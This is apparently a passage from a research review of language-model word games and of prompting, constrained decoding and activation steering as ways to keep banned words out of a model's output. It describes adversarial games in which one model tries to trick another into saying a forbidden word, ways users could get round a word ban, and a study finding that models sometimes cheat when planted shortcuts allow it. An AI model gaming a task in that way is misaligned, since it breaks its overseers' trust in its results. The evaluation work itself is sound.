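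The walkthrough in TextArena's *Create a Game* explains how the software runs the two-player game Don't Say It. The software draws two different words at random and gives each player a prompt containing only that player's own word. The prompt says that players can talk freely but should be subtle. The software searches each message for the opponent's word.

The check ignores capitalization and counts the word even when it appears inside a longer one. If the opponent's word were "ice", a player would lose by writing "nice" or "price". Some losses may therefore have nothing to do with the opponent's steering, and long messages make such losses more likely. The code also doesn't penalize a player for saying its own word, although the walkthrough describes the aim as winning "without revealing it explicitly". An attacker would lose for doing so in the 2024 self-play version of Adversarial Taboo.

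TextArena's Taboo keeps the game cooperative. EnvCommons publishes a ready-made version on GitHub, with 1,650 training tasks and 1,650 test tasks that use word lists on themes such as animals, food and television. The model under test gives the clues, and other language models fill the remaining roles. A program scores each game as 0, 0.5 or 1, converted from TextArena's scale of −1, 0 and 1. This single score is simpler than the two that Chalamalasetti and colleagues use for their version, and like their speed score, it depends partly on how well the teammate guesses.

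For its public ranking, TextArena uses TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. TrueSkill describes each player's skill with an average, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. Every model starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and both figures change after each match. All human players share one entry, called "Humanity", which therefore combines beginners with experts. Leaving draws aside, the predicted chance that player A beats player B is

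P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β represents how much a player's performance varies from game to game.

IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reported in 2025 that 216 models had played more than 100,000 games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with a rating of 29.6, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-Max with 28.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 with 27.5. Claude's lead over Gemini implies that it would win about 64% of their games, assuming TrueSkill's usual setting of β = 25/6 and little uncertainty in the ratings. The ratings cover all the games on the platform, from chess to negotiation, so a model could earn a high one while playing the word games badly.

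### Results for Don't Say It

The most recent results for Don't Say It alone come from Wang and colleagues in *Breaking the Impasse*. They had small Qwen3 models play against GPT-5.1 and two of Google's lighter Gemini models, all since replaced by newer models. Each figure in the table is Qwen's win rate over 768 games, with Qwen going first in half of them. A player wins only when its opponent says the word it was supposed to avoid, so the figures also show how often the GPT and Gemini models did so.

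| Opponent | Qwen3 4B, untrained | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 4B, trained on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.3% | 23.2% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.5% | 16.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.4% | 5.9% | 58.6% |

Against the untrained 8B model, GPT-5.1 said the word about four times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, although GPT-5.1 was much more capable. Longer messages or a greater willingness to follow the other player's lead could be the cause, but the win rates aren't enough to tell. Against the trained 4B model, the gaps between the three models were small enough that they could be due to chance, so the models' order depends on the attacker.

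The rate for a single model varies even more. GPT-5.1 said the word in 6% of games against one opponent and 57% against another, with the same rules and the same kind of target words. A single figure for its robustness in this game is meaningless without a description of the attacker. The lowest rates probably overstate its robustness, because the untrained Qwen models had only been pretrained. They were not good at following instructions and may often have failed to attack at all.

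Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version that takes words from the whole English vocabulary, including rare and abstract ones, and allows 10 turns instead of 20. The trained 4B model's average win rate fell from 56.7% to 22.9%. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that abstract words are hard to draw out, but the shorter games would have lowered the win rate anyway.

### What a rating says about obedience

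A rating in Don't Say It can show which of two models is more likely to win under the same conditions, but not how often either says a forbidden word. If two models play 100 games and each wins 50, each has said the other's word 50 times. If two other models draw all 100 of their games, neither has said the word once. Both pairs have even results, so a rating system that uses only wins, losses and draws gives no basis for rating the second pair above the first.

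The duel also combines attack and defence in one result, so a model can rise in the ranking by getting better at trapping opponents without getting better at avoiding traps itself. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid a competitor's name would need better defence.

As in the banana game, the player doesn't know which word to avoid, so even a model's careless replies are not disobedience in the usual sense.

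Conditions unrelated to either skill can change the result as well. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had copies of the same model play each other in different languages. They used six TextArena games, none of them word games, and swapped the players' roles to cancel out any advantage from going first. They measured the result as

margin = (wins − losses) / games,

so a model that plays equally well in every language should score about 0. At noughts and crosses, Google's Gemma 4 E4B averaged +0.25 when it played in English and −0.22 when it played in German. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20. Nothing about the model itself had changed.

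Part of such a gap can come from the format of the answers. A player that submits an invalid move in these games gets a chance to correct it and loses if it fails, so a model can fall behind because it writes its moves in the wrong form. Cheng and colleagues could detect the effect of language because both players were the same model, whereas in a match between two different models the same weakness would look like a lack of skill.

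For a developer choosing between two chatbots, a more useful test would be to forbid the same word in both system prompts, have the same attacker play against each chatbot, and count how often each one says the word. Running the same conversations without that instruction would show how much of the avoidance was due to it.

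## Training models on the game

Researchers can also use word games to train models. The best-known attempt is SPAG (Self-Play of Adversarial Game), which Pengyu Cheng and colleagues at Tencent presented in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. They took the idea from AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, and hoped that Adversarial Taboo could improve models' reasoning in a similar way, not make them more obedient. The two models they trained, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, are now several generations old, so the study is interesting mainly for its method and controls.

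### How SPAG works

The Tencent researchers describe the game as a zero-sum Markov game. "Zero-sum" means that one player's gain is the other's loss. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the next move. Here the state is the target word plus everything the players have said, and a move adds one message. Let R be 1 if the attacker wins, −1 if the defender wins and 0 for a tie. The objective is then

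max over μ, min over ν, of E[R],

where μ and ν are the attacker's and defender's ways of choosing messages and E[R] is the average result. The attacker tries to push this average up and the defender tries to push it down. One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. Since a wrong guess loses the game under SPAG's rules, R can be 1 even when the defender never said the word.

The models did not follow the rules reliably at first, so the researchers had GPT-4 play against itself, one game for each of 30,000 common words, and trained the models to imitate the winners' messages. Each model then played against a copy of itself, using words from a list of the 50,000 most frequent in a large collection of American English, with at most five turns per game. The researchers trained each model on the results and repeated the process with a new copy, for three rounds in all.

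In self-play the model learned only from the winning side. For each of the winner's messages u_t, training tried to increase

[P_new(u_t) / P_old(u_t)] · r_t,

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities of that message before and after the update, and r_t is the message's share of the reward. Later messages get larger shares, so in a five-turn game the last one counts about 2.4 times as much as the first. A penalty kept the new model close to the old one. The researchers also mixed in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers, to preserve the model's other abilities. They left out the losers' messages because learning from them had made training unstable and damaged the models' general use of language.

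SPAG trains only on the winner's messages, so it rewards a defender for detecting the word rather than for avoiding it. A defender normally wins by guessing the word. If it says the word, training reinforces the attacker's messages but does not directly correct the defender's mistake. If it avoids the word for five turns without guessing it, the game is a tie and is not used for training.

Training can even reward a defender for nearly saying the target word. In one sample game the target was "vaccine", and the attacker asked how people can protect themselves from disease. The defender answered "through vaccination", then guessed "vaccine" on its next turn and won. The checking program looks for plurals and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", so it let "vaccination" pass. Training on a game like this would make both of the defender's messages more likely.

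### How much of the reasoning gain comes from self-play

The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions, seven on reasoning and one on general knowledge, and took the geometric mean of the scores.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Alpaca only (best of three rounds) | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.20 | 55.80 |
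| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |
| Imitation and self-play on 20 Questions | 47.79 | – |
| Imitation and self-play on Guess My City | 48.78 | – |

Self-play did not produce all of the headline gains of 3.41 points for LLaMA and 2.54 for Baichuan. The fairest control is the model that imitated GPT-4's games and was then trained on Alpaca, because the self-play models also had both kinds of training. Against that control, the gains shrink to 1.38 and 0.95 points, about 40% of the original figures. Even these may be generous, since the final models had three rounds of self-play. The researchers compare the control with the model after one round, whose lead is only 0.49 points for LLaMA and 0.29 for Baichuan. They give no margins of error, so a lead that small could be noise. The steady rise from round to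 round in both models is better evidence that self-play had an effect.

It is less clear that the contest between attacker and defender was responsible. In 20 Questions and Guess My City, one player asks questions to identify an object or a city, and neither player tries to trick the other. Models trained on these games did worse than LLaMA without game training. But they had only 10,000 games of self-play, whereas SPAG's word list allowed up to 50,000 per round, and Guess My City covers only cities. SPAG's advantage could come from more practice on more varied topics. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) isolated the competitive element in another field and found no measurable benefit, with 28 wins, 29 losses and 9 ties in a blinded comparison.

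### What SPAG's win rates leave out

The models' win rates against GPT-4 on 168 words for everyday objects also rose with every round of self-play, and later versions defended better against the same attackers. Games and messages both became shorter, as one would expect from a reward that favours quick wins.

The Tencent researchers calculated the win rate as

(wins + ½ ties) / (wins + losses + ties),

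and left out any game in which a player broke the rules. For a measure of skill this is defensible. For a measure of obedience it removes the very games that matter. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 60 games out of 100 and wins 30 of the other 40. Its win rate would be 75%, the same as that of a model that kept the rules throughout and won 75 games. The researchers do not say how many games they discarded, so the rising win rates are compatible with rule-keeping that improved, stayed the same or got worse.

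They also did not check how the models were winning, and they write in their limitations section that it "remains unclear" whether the models had learned to cheat or bluff. The worry is reasonable. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in a range of text games, including Don't Say It, and found that many current models sometimes cheat when they can.

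### Newer self-play studies

Later researchers have mostly used SPAG as a baseline. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) applied its training method to other competitive games, where it performed worse than both a newer method and plain imitation. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues used SPAG to train Qwen3 4B on Don't Say It. The model's average win rate against three commercial models rose from 3.4% to 26.2%, compared with 56.7% under their own method.

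Their explanation for the gap is that self-play tends to stall. In the kind of training they use, a model learns from the difference between a game's result, R, and the average result for that role, b:

A = R − b.

If nearly every game ends the same way, b almost equals R, so A is almost zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. To detect this, Wang, Luo and colleagues keep two running averages, one that follows recent games and one that changes slowly. When the two agree and the outcomes hardly vary, the program subtracts the highest average reached so far in training from the common outcome, which makes it look worse, and the lowest from rare outcomes, which makes them look better.

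In a word-avoidance game, this could have a perverse effect. Suppose two copies of a model had learned to avoid saying the other's word so well that almost every game was a draw. A developer who wanted obedience would welcome that result, but the training program would treat it as an impasse. It would mark down the draws and soften the penalty for the occasional game in which a model did say the word. It is unclear whether this happened in practice, and the published win rates can't settle it because they count a draw and a loss alike.

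Training on social games, including two about bargaining, seemed to help with other tasks. Qwen3 4B's average score on eight sets of maths and general questions rose from 31.1 to 38.7, compared with 35.1 using SPAG's method. But the starting model had only been pretrained, and the study compares it only with models trained on games. Some of the gain may come from practice at reasoning before answering in a fixed format, which many other kinds of training would also provide.

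Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reused 23,000 of SPAG's GPT-4 games and added 9,000 from newer models. They tested whether training a model to imitate these games helps it in seven strategy games, including an auction. Llama 3 8B averaged 56.5 after imitating Taboo, 55.2 after 20 Questions and 53.4 after Guess My City. This agrees with SPAG's finding that Taboo is the better game for training.

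Imitating Taboo raised Qwen3 14B's average score from 57.7 to 58.0, if the untrained model's average is calculated from its seven listed scores. The published average for the untrained model is 51.5, which would make the gain much larger. Against the recalculated average, imitating either of the other two games made Qwen3 worse. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own games, raised the average to 59.9 in a standard version. The researchers' own version, which adjusts each update for how the opponent is likely to learn in response, raised it to 61.7. These are gains in strategy, and none of the seven games tests whether a model can keep to a word rule.

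### Playpen and transfer to unseen games

*Playpen*, by Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, addresses obedience more directly because it uses the *clembench* games, including ordinary Taboo, and keeps their separate scores for valid play and success. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games, then tested it on new rounds of those games and on games it had not practised, such as Codenames. Unlike the models in SPAG, this one could already follow instructions before the training.

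They compared three training methods. In imitation, the model copied about 7,000 successful games played by other models. In preference training, it saw pairs of messages from the same point in a game, one from a successful game and one from a worse continuation, and learned to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it played each game eight times and learned from the differences between its scores. The last column of the table gives results on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions.

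| Training | Valid play, trained games | Quality, trained games | Valid play, unseen games | Quality, unseen games | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33.2 | 54.5% | 45.1 | 76.9 |
| Imitation | 70.5% | 56.9 | 50.6% | 44.6 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 71.9% | 46.3 | 48.3% | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 43.3 | 67.4% | 50.3 | 76.7 |

Imitation made the model much better at the games it had practised, but it completed fewer valid games of other kinds and became worse at following instructions in general. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced valid play on the trained games but raised it by 13 points on unseen ones, and the IFEval score barely changed. Horst and colleagues suggest that a model that plays for itself learns something general about following instructions, whereas one that copies transcripts learns habits specific to particular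 games. Imitating the same games did less harm to a bigger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on unseen games too, though its IFEval score still fell from 85.2 to 79.4.

*Playpen* cannot show how much Taboo contributed, because Taboo supplied only 8% of the imitation examples and the scores combine all the games. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5 4B on single roles in nine games. Training as Taboo's clue-giver lowered the model's quality as a guesser by 13.3 points, and training as a guesser lowered its quality as a clue-giver by 12.5. With only 20 test games per role, a handful of results could account for either figure. Still, there was no sign that training in one role helped with the other, even though both kinds of training changed the model's weights in similar ways. Across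 the word games, training on spatial games, such as exploring rooms or describing grids, helped more than training on other word games.

The largest test of transfer so far is the LM Playschool Challenge of 2026, in which teams trained small models using *Playpen* and the organisers scored them on hidden games. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) reproduces the official results. Eight of the eleven entries beat their own untrained models on familiar kinds of game, but only four did so on unseen kinds. All four used the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, which had scored just 3.7 out of 100 on the unseen games before training, so its score could not fall much. Every entry that started from a larger model got worse on the unseen kinds.

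### Winning and obeying

In their challenge entry, *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) trained the 2B model in stages. Imitating whole games taught the model the rules, raising valid play from 28.6% to 85.6%. Two later versions of the training, which concentrated on single moves, made it a better player, raising quality from 53.5 to 68.6, while valid play fell slightly to 83.3%.

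In Li's entry, little of that rule-keeping carried over to unseen kinds of game. Valid play rose from 47.3% to 82.6% on familiar kinds but fell slightly on unseen ones, from 35.2% to 33.1%. Quality in the unseen games that the model did complete rose from 10.6 to 23.8. Most of the improvement on unseen games came from variants of Wordle, the game that Li had singled out for extra training. The model's average on general tests hardly changed, even though its score on one of them, IFEval, fell from 68.5 to 51.9.

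Training on these games reliably makes models better at winning and can teach them the rules of games they have practised. It has not been shown to make them better at obeying word rules in general, and imitation training often makes them worse at following other instructions. *Playpen*'s reinforcement learning is the most hopeful exception, but its gains were in playing games, and its IFEval score did not rise. None of the studies measured obedience to a word ban on its own. SPAG's defender is never told which word it must avoid, and *Playpen*'s figures for valid play combine many games and many kinds of error, including moves in the wrong format.

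## Describing a word without using the banned ones

Ordinary Taboo tests obedience more directly than SPAG's games, because the clue-giver's prompt lists the words to avoid. It also shows how much avoiding those words weakens the clue, because a partner still has to guess the target word from it.

### Taboo in clembench

For *clembench*, Chalamalasetti and colleagues drew about 60 target words from an English frequency list, in equal groups of common, less common and rare words. They took three banned words for each target from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus. The clue-giver sees each wrong guess before writing another clue, for up to three tries.

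The speed score, 100 divided by the number of guesses needed, covers only the games that a pair completes. An aborted game does not count as a zero and only lowers the pair's rate of valid play. Having two figures makes it possible to distinguish a model that cannot follow the instructions from one that follows them but plays badly. The results from 2023 show why this matters, although the models are long out of date. The last column, calculated from the published success rates, gives the share of all games in which the guesser found the word.

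| Clue-giver | Guesser | Valid play | Speed score | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94.9% | 76.2 | 81% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 93.6 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 69.5% | 62.6 | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 72.0 | 51% |
| Claude 1.3 | Claude 1.3 | 76.9% | 68.8 | 63% |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 28.8% | 76.5 | 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 13B | 5.1% | 100.0 | 5% |

Vicuna, a small open model, has a perfect speed score because it completed only three games and guessed right at once in each. GPT-3 and GPT-4 have nearly the same speed score, but GPT-4 completed more than three times as many games. Chalamalasetti and colleagues think that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had similar word knowledge and that further training on human feedback made GPT-3.5 better at following the prompt.

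When GPT-3.5 played itself, rare words were harder to convey than common ones, but they did not make the rules harder to follow. Its speed score fell from 87 for common words to 57 for rare ones, while its rate of valid play was 75% for both.

The speed score can be misleading even when a pair completes most of its games. GPT-4's clues won fewer games overall with GPT-3.5 guessing than with GPT-4 guessing, yet they earned a higher speed score, 93.6 compared with 76.2. A third of the games with GPT-3.5 guessing were aborted, and if it tended to break the rules when it was unsure, mostly easy words would have been left to score. Chalamalasetti and colleagues use the 93.6 as evidence that GPT-4 gives better clues than GPT-3.5. The share of games won also supports this, though less dramatically. With GPT-3.5 guessing, GPT-4's clues won 63% of games and GPT-3.5's won 51%.

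Valid play depends on following the format as well as obeying the word ban. One game, with the target "Israel", ended because the clue did not begin with the required label "CLUE:". Chalamalasetti and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4 fell short of 100% at such a simple game, and suggested that instructions of the form "don't say X" might be especially hard for models. Their figures can't be used to test this, because the researchers counted a missing label and a forbidden word as the same kind of failure.

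The program can also be too lenient. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, reproduce a game in which Llama 3.1 405B had to describe "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". Its first clue was "something that is not pleasing to the eye". The 2023 prompt forbids parts of the restricted words, and "pleasing" is part of "displeasing", but the program passed the clue on. (The guess was "eyesore".)

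### Scores since 2023

*clembench* also combines its two measures into a single figure, the clemscore:

clemscore = average valid play (%) × average quality / 100,

where both averages run over all the games in the collection and quality is each game's own score, such as speed in Taboo. Multiplying them prevents a model like Vicuna from ranking highly on a handful of completed games.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard of these scores. Its best model in July 2025 was OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Schlangen and colleagues, who compared that model with people on four games. The people followed the format rules in every game and averaged 86.9 for quality, against 82.2 for o3-mini. On Taboo alone, people scored 80.5, while GPT-4 had scored 76.2 two years earlier. If the words were similarly difficult, the best models were already close to human speed at that time in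 the games they completed.

The LM Playschool Challenge provides newer figures, though for small models. Across its public games, the clemscore of untrained Qwen3.5 models rose with size, from 10.7 for the 2B version to 26.7 for 4B, 31.9 for 9B and 60.3 for 27B. Li also reports results for Taboo alone. The untrained 2B model followed the rules in 93.3% of its games, almost as many as GPT-4 in 2023, but it played poorly, with a speed score of only 8.6. Li's training raised these figures to 100% and 47.8.

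### Three ways to keep a word out

*clembench* gives a model the rules and relies on it to follow them. Candussio and colleagues compared this approach with two others that act on the model while it writes. They copied 194 Italian cards from the board game by hand and asked for one description of at most 30 words per card, with no second clue after a wrong guess.

The experiment used Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it answers, it was also run without reasoning, by starting its reply with a marker that makes it go straight to the final answer. As a baseline, each model described the same targets without being told that any words were banned.

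**Prompting.** The prompt lists the restricted words and tells the model not to use them or any word with the same root.

In **constrained decoding**, a program overrides the model's next-token probabilities. It sets the raw score of a forbidden token to −∞, which reduces the token's probability to exactly zero and divides its former probability among the remaining tokens.

Deciding which tokens to block is difficult because a word can be made of several. Candussio and colleagues first tried a fixed list. For each banned word, a program finds the stem and the dictionary form, then blocks every token that starts with either form and every token that is itself the start of either. In English, a ban on "sauce" would block "sauces" and "saucepan", and also "sa" and "sau", which the model could otherwise use to build the word from pieces.

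Blocking everything that begins with a restricted word can block far too much. One card has the target *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, and its restricted words include the phrase *per la miseria*, roughly "for goodness' sake". The program treated the phrase as three separate words, including *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"), which are hard to avoid in an Italian sentence. It also blocked longer words that begin with them, such as the Italian for "permitting" and *larghezza* ("width"). The card blocked 2,171 tokens, more than four times the average of 469.

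Those 2,171 tokens are less than 1% of Gemma's vocabulary, but they include "for" and "the", so losing them affects every sentence of a description, while losing a thousand rare tokens would hardly matter.

In the second version of constrained decoding, a program checks each word after the model completes it, rather than blocking anything in advance. If the word's stem matches a forbidden one, the program goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model continue from there. Candussio and colleagues explain that for *accipicchia*, the program would step in if the model wrote a restricted word such as *caspita*, another exclamation, but would leave *per* and *la* alone. They don't explain how it avoids blocking those two words, given that both versions find stems the same way.

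**Activation steering** changes the model's internal signals. As Gemma processes text, each of its 34 layers passes on a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that people would recognise. Google has published sparse autoencoders for Gemma, and Candussio and colleagues used one with about 65,000 features at layer 29.

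To find the feature for a restricted word, they gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and chose the feature that responded most strongly to it. They averaged the directions of a card's k features,

d = (d₁ + … + d_k) / k,

and then changed the layer's numbers each time Gemma produced a token:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · d.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, which keeps the push proportional to the signal, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from the forbidden concepts. The prompt in this condition did not mention the restricted words.

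The averaging may weaken the method, because on a card with five restricted words, each word's direction receives only a fifth of the total push. The strongest feature may also be the wrong one, since a feature can respond to a word without much influencing whether the model says it.

### What each method prevented

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained no restricted word, no related form and no target word. The figures in brackets are the percentages that contained the target word.

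| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0 (1.5) | 24.7 (12.9) | 34.0 (4.1) |
| Prompting | 91.2 (1.5) | 72.2 (3.1) | 97.4 (2.1) |
| Fixed ban list | 98.5 (1.5) | 82.5 (17.5) | 92.3 (7.7) |
| Backtracking | 96.4 (3.6) | 82.0 (17.5) | 87.1 (12.4) |
| Steering | 55.7 (1.0) | – | – |

Between a quarter and a third of descriptions were valid even when the models had no rule to follow, so a fairer measure is how much each method reduced the use of restricted words and their relatives. Gemma used at least one in 64.4% of descriptions with no rule, 43.3% with steering, 7.2% with an instruction, and none with either kind of constrained decoding.

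Steering removed about a third of the violations, fewer than prompting did. But the steered Gemma had no instruction to follow, so the 55.7% measures the effect of steering alone. Candussio and colleagues did not test steering combined with an ordinary instruction, which is how a developer would be more likely to use it.

Reasoning seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b a great deal in avoiding the restricted words. It used one of them or a related form in 24.7% of its descriptions without reasoning, compared with 1.5% (three of 194 cards) with reasoning. A model that reasons can draft a description, check it against the list and change it before answering.

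However, the two versions of gpt-oss-20b also differed in whether they used a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Candussio and colleagues applied it only when the model reasoned, to stop it from getting stuck in loops during long reasoning. In widely used software for running models, this penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, where the restricted words were listed, so it could have acted as a mild form of constrained decoding. The penalty is unlikely to account for the whole improvement, but measuring how much came from reasoning would require using the same penalty in both conditions.

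Almost all the remaining failures under constrained decoding were descriptions that used the target word, which the program did not block and the prompt did not forbid. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 17.5% of its descriptions under either version. Blocking the obvious related words may have made the target one of the most likely words left. But the model also used the target in 12.9% of descriptions when there was no rule, so blocking explains only some of these failures. The rate was lowest, at 3.1%, when the prompt listed the restricted words, perhaps because the list made it clearer that the task was a guessing game.

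These leaks are also why prompting appears to beat constrained decoding for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, by 97.4% to 92.3%. A developer could remove most of the leaks by adding the target word to the blocked list. Constrained decoding was still the most reliable way to keep listed words out of a text for every model.

Setting a banned word's probability to zero is also more robust than instructing the model not to use it, although nobody in this study was trying to break the rule. A user can argue against an instruction or make it less prominent by prolonging the conversation, but neither tactic affects a program that blocks the word. The user can still ask for something the list doesn't cover, such as a translation or the word spelled out with spaces. The method also requires control over the model's token scores, which a company that rents a model from someone else may not have.

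People also broke the rule sometimes. Eight people described cards for the same study, some spontaneously, as if speaking, and some in writing after time to think. Under the strict rule, which forbids related forms, 82.1% of the spontaneous descriptions and 97.5% of the careful ones were valid. Nearly all the spontaneous failures used a related form, not the restricted word itself. Given an instruction, Gemma followed the rule somewhat more often than people describing cards spontaneously, and gpt-oss-20b with reasoning followed it about as often as people who had time to think.

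### Whether people could guess the word

To find out how informative the models' descriptions were, Candussio and colleagues showed them to the same eight people and asked for the target word. The counts below are estimated from the published percentages and match them exactly.

| Descriptions | Guessed correctly | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Models, prompting | 23.4% | 15 of 64 |
| Models, steering | 31.0% | 9 of 29 |
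| Models, constrained decoding | 38.1% | 24 of 63 |
| People, written carefully | 85% | – |
| People, spontaneous | 95% | – |

The largest gap by far is between people and models. The two groups described different cards, but easier cards could hardly explain a difference of nearly 50 points. The careful human descriptions are the fairer comparison because, according to Candussio and colleagues, the spontaneous ones had an advantage: speakers could refine them in real time, and the models could not.

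Many of the models' descriptions failed for reasons unrelated to the rule. The researchers judged 25 of the 160 descriptions they examined to be nonsensical or unconnected to the target. Gemma described *semolino* (semolina) as a hard round bump on the skin when steered, and as a small drop of salty liquid under constrained decoding. For *falegname* (carpenter), gpt-oss-20b described the craft of woodworking, which would lead a guesser to the trade instead of the person. These models misunderstood the word or described the wrong thing, and larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

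The differences between the three methods are much less certain. Even if every guess were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between prompting and constrained decoding about 7% of the time. The guesses were not quite independent, because the same people guessed many cards and each card appeared twice. There were only 29 steered descriptions, too few to rank steering with confidence.

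Descriptions that included the target word may also have widened the gap. Candussio and colleagues do not report removing such descriptions before showing the set to people. If they kept them, and the word appeared as often as in the full set, about six of the 63 descriptions produced by constrained decoding would have included it. Without those six easy successes, the rate for constrained decoding would be nearer 32%.

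Automatic guessers gave some support to the ranking. Candussio and colleagues had Gemma and gpt-oss-20b read every description and checked whether the target was among their ten likeliest continuations. In five of the six combinations of clue-giver and guesser, descriptions from constrained decoding did better than those from prompting. For example, when Gemma read its own descriptions, it succeeded with 17.5% of those made with the fixed ban list and 11.3% of those made by prompting. (The exception was gpt-oss-20b reading the descriptions it had written without reasoning.)

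Candussio and colleagues suggest that telling a model not to use certain words makes it overcautious and therefore vague, whereas blocking those words forces it to find a more exact paraphrase. That is plausible, but they did not measure how vague the descriptions were.

They argue that steering leads to informative descriptions because it preserves the model's grasp of the forbidden concepts while discouraging the words. This is harder to accept. A simpler explanation is that 43.3% of Gemma's steered descriptions still contained a restricted word or a close relative, and board-game designers choose those words because they give the answer away. The automatic results fit this explanation, since Gemma guessed best from its own descriptions when there was no rule (24.7%) and next best from the steered ones (21.1%).

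Steering evidently also affected more than the intended concepts. About 45% of the steered descriptions that people read switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6% of those from constrained decoding and none from prompting. The program that checked for violations was built for Italian, so it could have missed a restricted word in translation, in which case 55.7% would be too high.

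### Obeying the rule and communicating

Candussio and colleagues conclude from these results that obedience and communication are in tension and that developers cannot control them independently. Some of the evidence supports this, since restricted words are informative and Gemma could guess a word more easily from its own description when it had been allowed to use them.

Obeying the rule does not always make descriptions less clear. For Gemma, constrained decoding produced descriptions that were both more compliant and more informative than those from prompting. The researchers also observe that the automatic guessers' success was broadly stable across methods, which suggests that better compliance did not make descriptions worse. People's careful descriptions are stronger evidence, since they were 97.5% compliant and other people guessed 85% of them. The rule allows plenty of good clues,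 but the models were not skilled enough to find them.

Banning words may harm the output of small models more than that of larger ones. When a program blocks the likeliest word, the model has to continue with one it considered less likely, so the quality of the result depends on how good its alternatives are. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) use this as a stress test, changing token scores while a model is writing to push it away from its usual wording, without telling it anything in the prompt. They argue that ordinary tests overstate models' abilities by letting them keep to their usual wording, whereas safety rules and long system prompts regularly force them away from it in real use. If they are right, a developer who blocks words should test the whole chatbot again with the block in place, and not only check that the words are gone.

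### The claim that models are weak guessers

Candussio and colleagues also conclude that models are much weaker guessers than people, but the evidence for this is poor because the models and the people did different tasks. People read a description and wrote down a word. When a model read the description, the researchers instead measured the probability it gave to the target word's first token coming next.

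A chatbot can be about to give the right answer and still assign the answer's first token a low probability, because its reply may start with an article, a quotation mark or the Italian for "the word is". The measure can also be too high, because several words can share the same first token, but the results suggest that this was rare.

The test covered 26 combinations of description set and guesser, each with 194 cards. The target's first token was never the most likely continuation in 24 of them, and it was the most likely for only one card in each of the other two. Even a poor guesser ought to get more than two successes in about 5,000 attempts with a board game's everyday words, and the score stayed at zero even when the description contained the answer. Under the fixed ban list, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning wrote 34 descriptions that contained the target word. When the same model read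 that set of descriptions, the target's first token was among its ten most likely continuations for only four cards, so it must have missed at least 30 answers that were printed in the text.

Gemma did better on this measure, which is some evidence that it picked up part of the meaning. The target word was among its ten most likely continuations 25% of the time with people's careful descriptions and 10% of the time with their spontaneous ones. The spontaneous descriptions were fragmentary, and a transcript leaves out the exchange that made them effective. These figures cannot show how far Gemma is behind people, because Gemma had ten chances at a first token and a person had one guess at a word.

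*clembench* comes closer to the real task, because its guesser has to write a whole word. GPT-4 found the target in 81% of its games in 2023, with up to three clues and three guesses per game. The games were in English, and GPT-4 played both roles, which may have helped if its clues suited its own associations. Still, the 81% success rate is strong evidence that some language models can guess words from indirect descriptions. Qwen3.5 2B's speed score of 8.6 suggests that very small models are bad at the game, but we can't tell from the score whether the problem was the clues or the guesses.

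Candussio and colleagues included two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only as clue-givers and on ten cards. When Gemma guessed, the target was among its ten most likely continuations for 25% of Claude's descriptions, 30% of Gemini's, and 30% of those that people wrote for the same cards.

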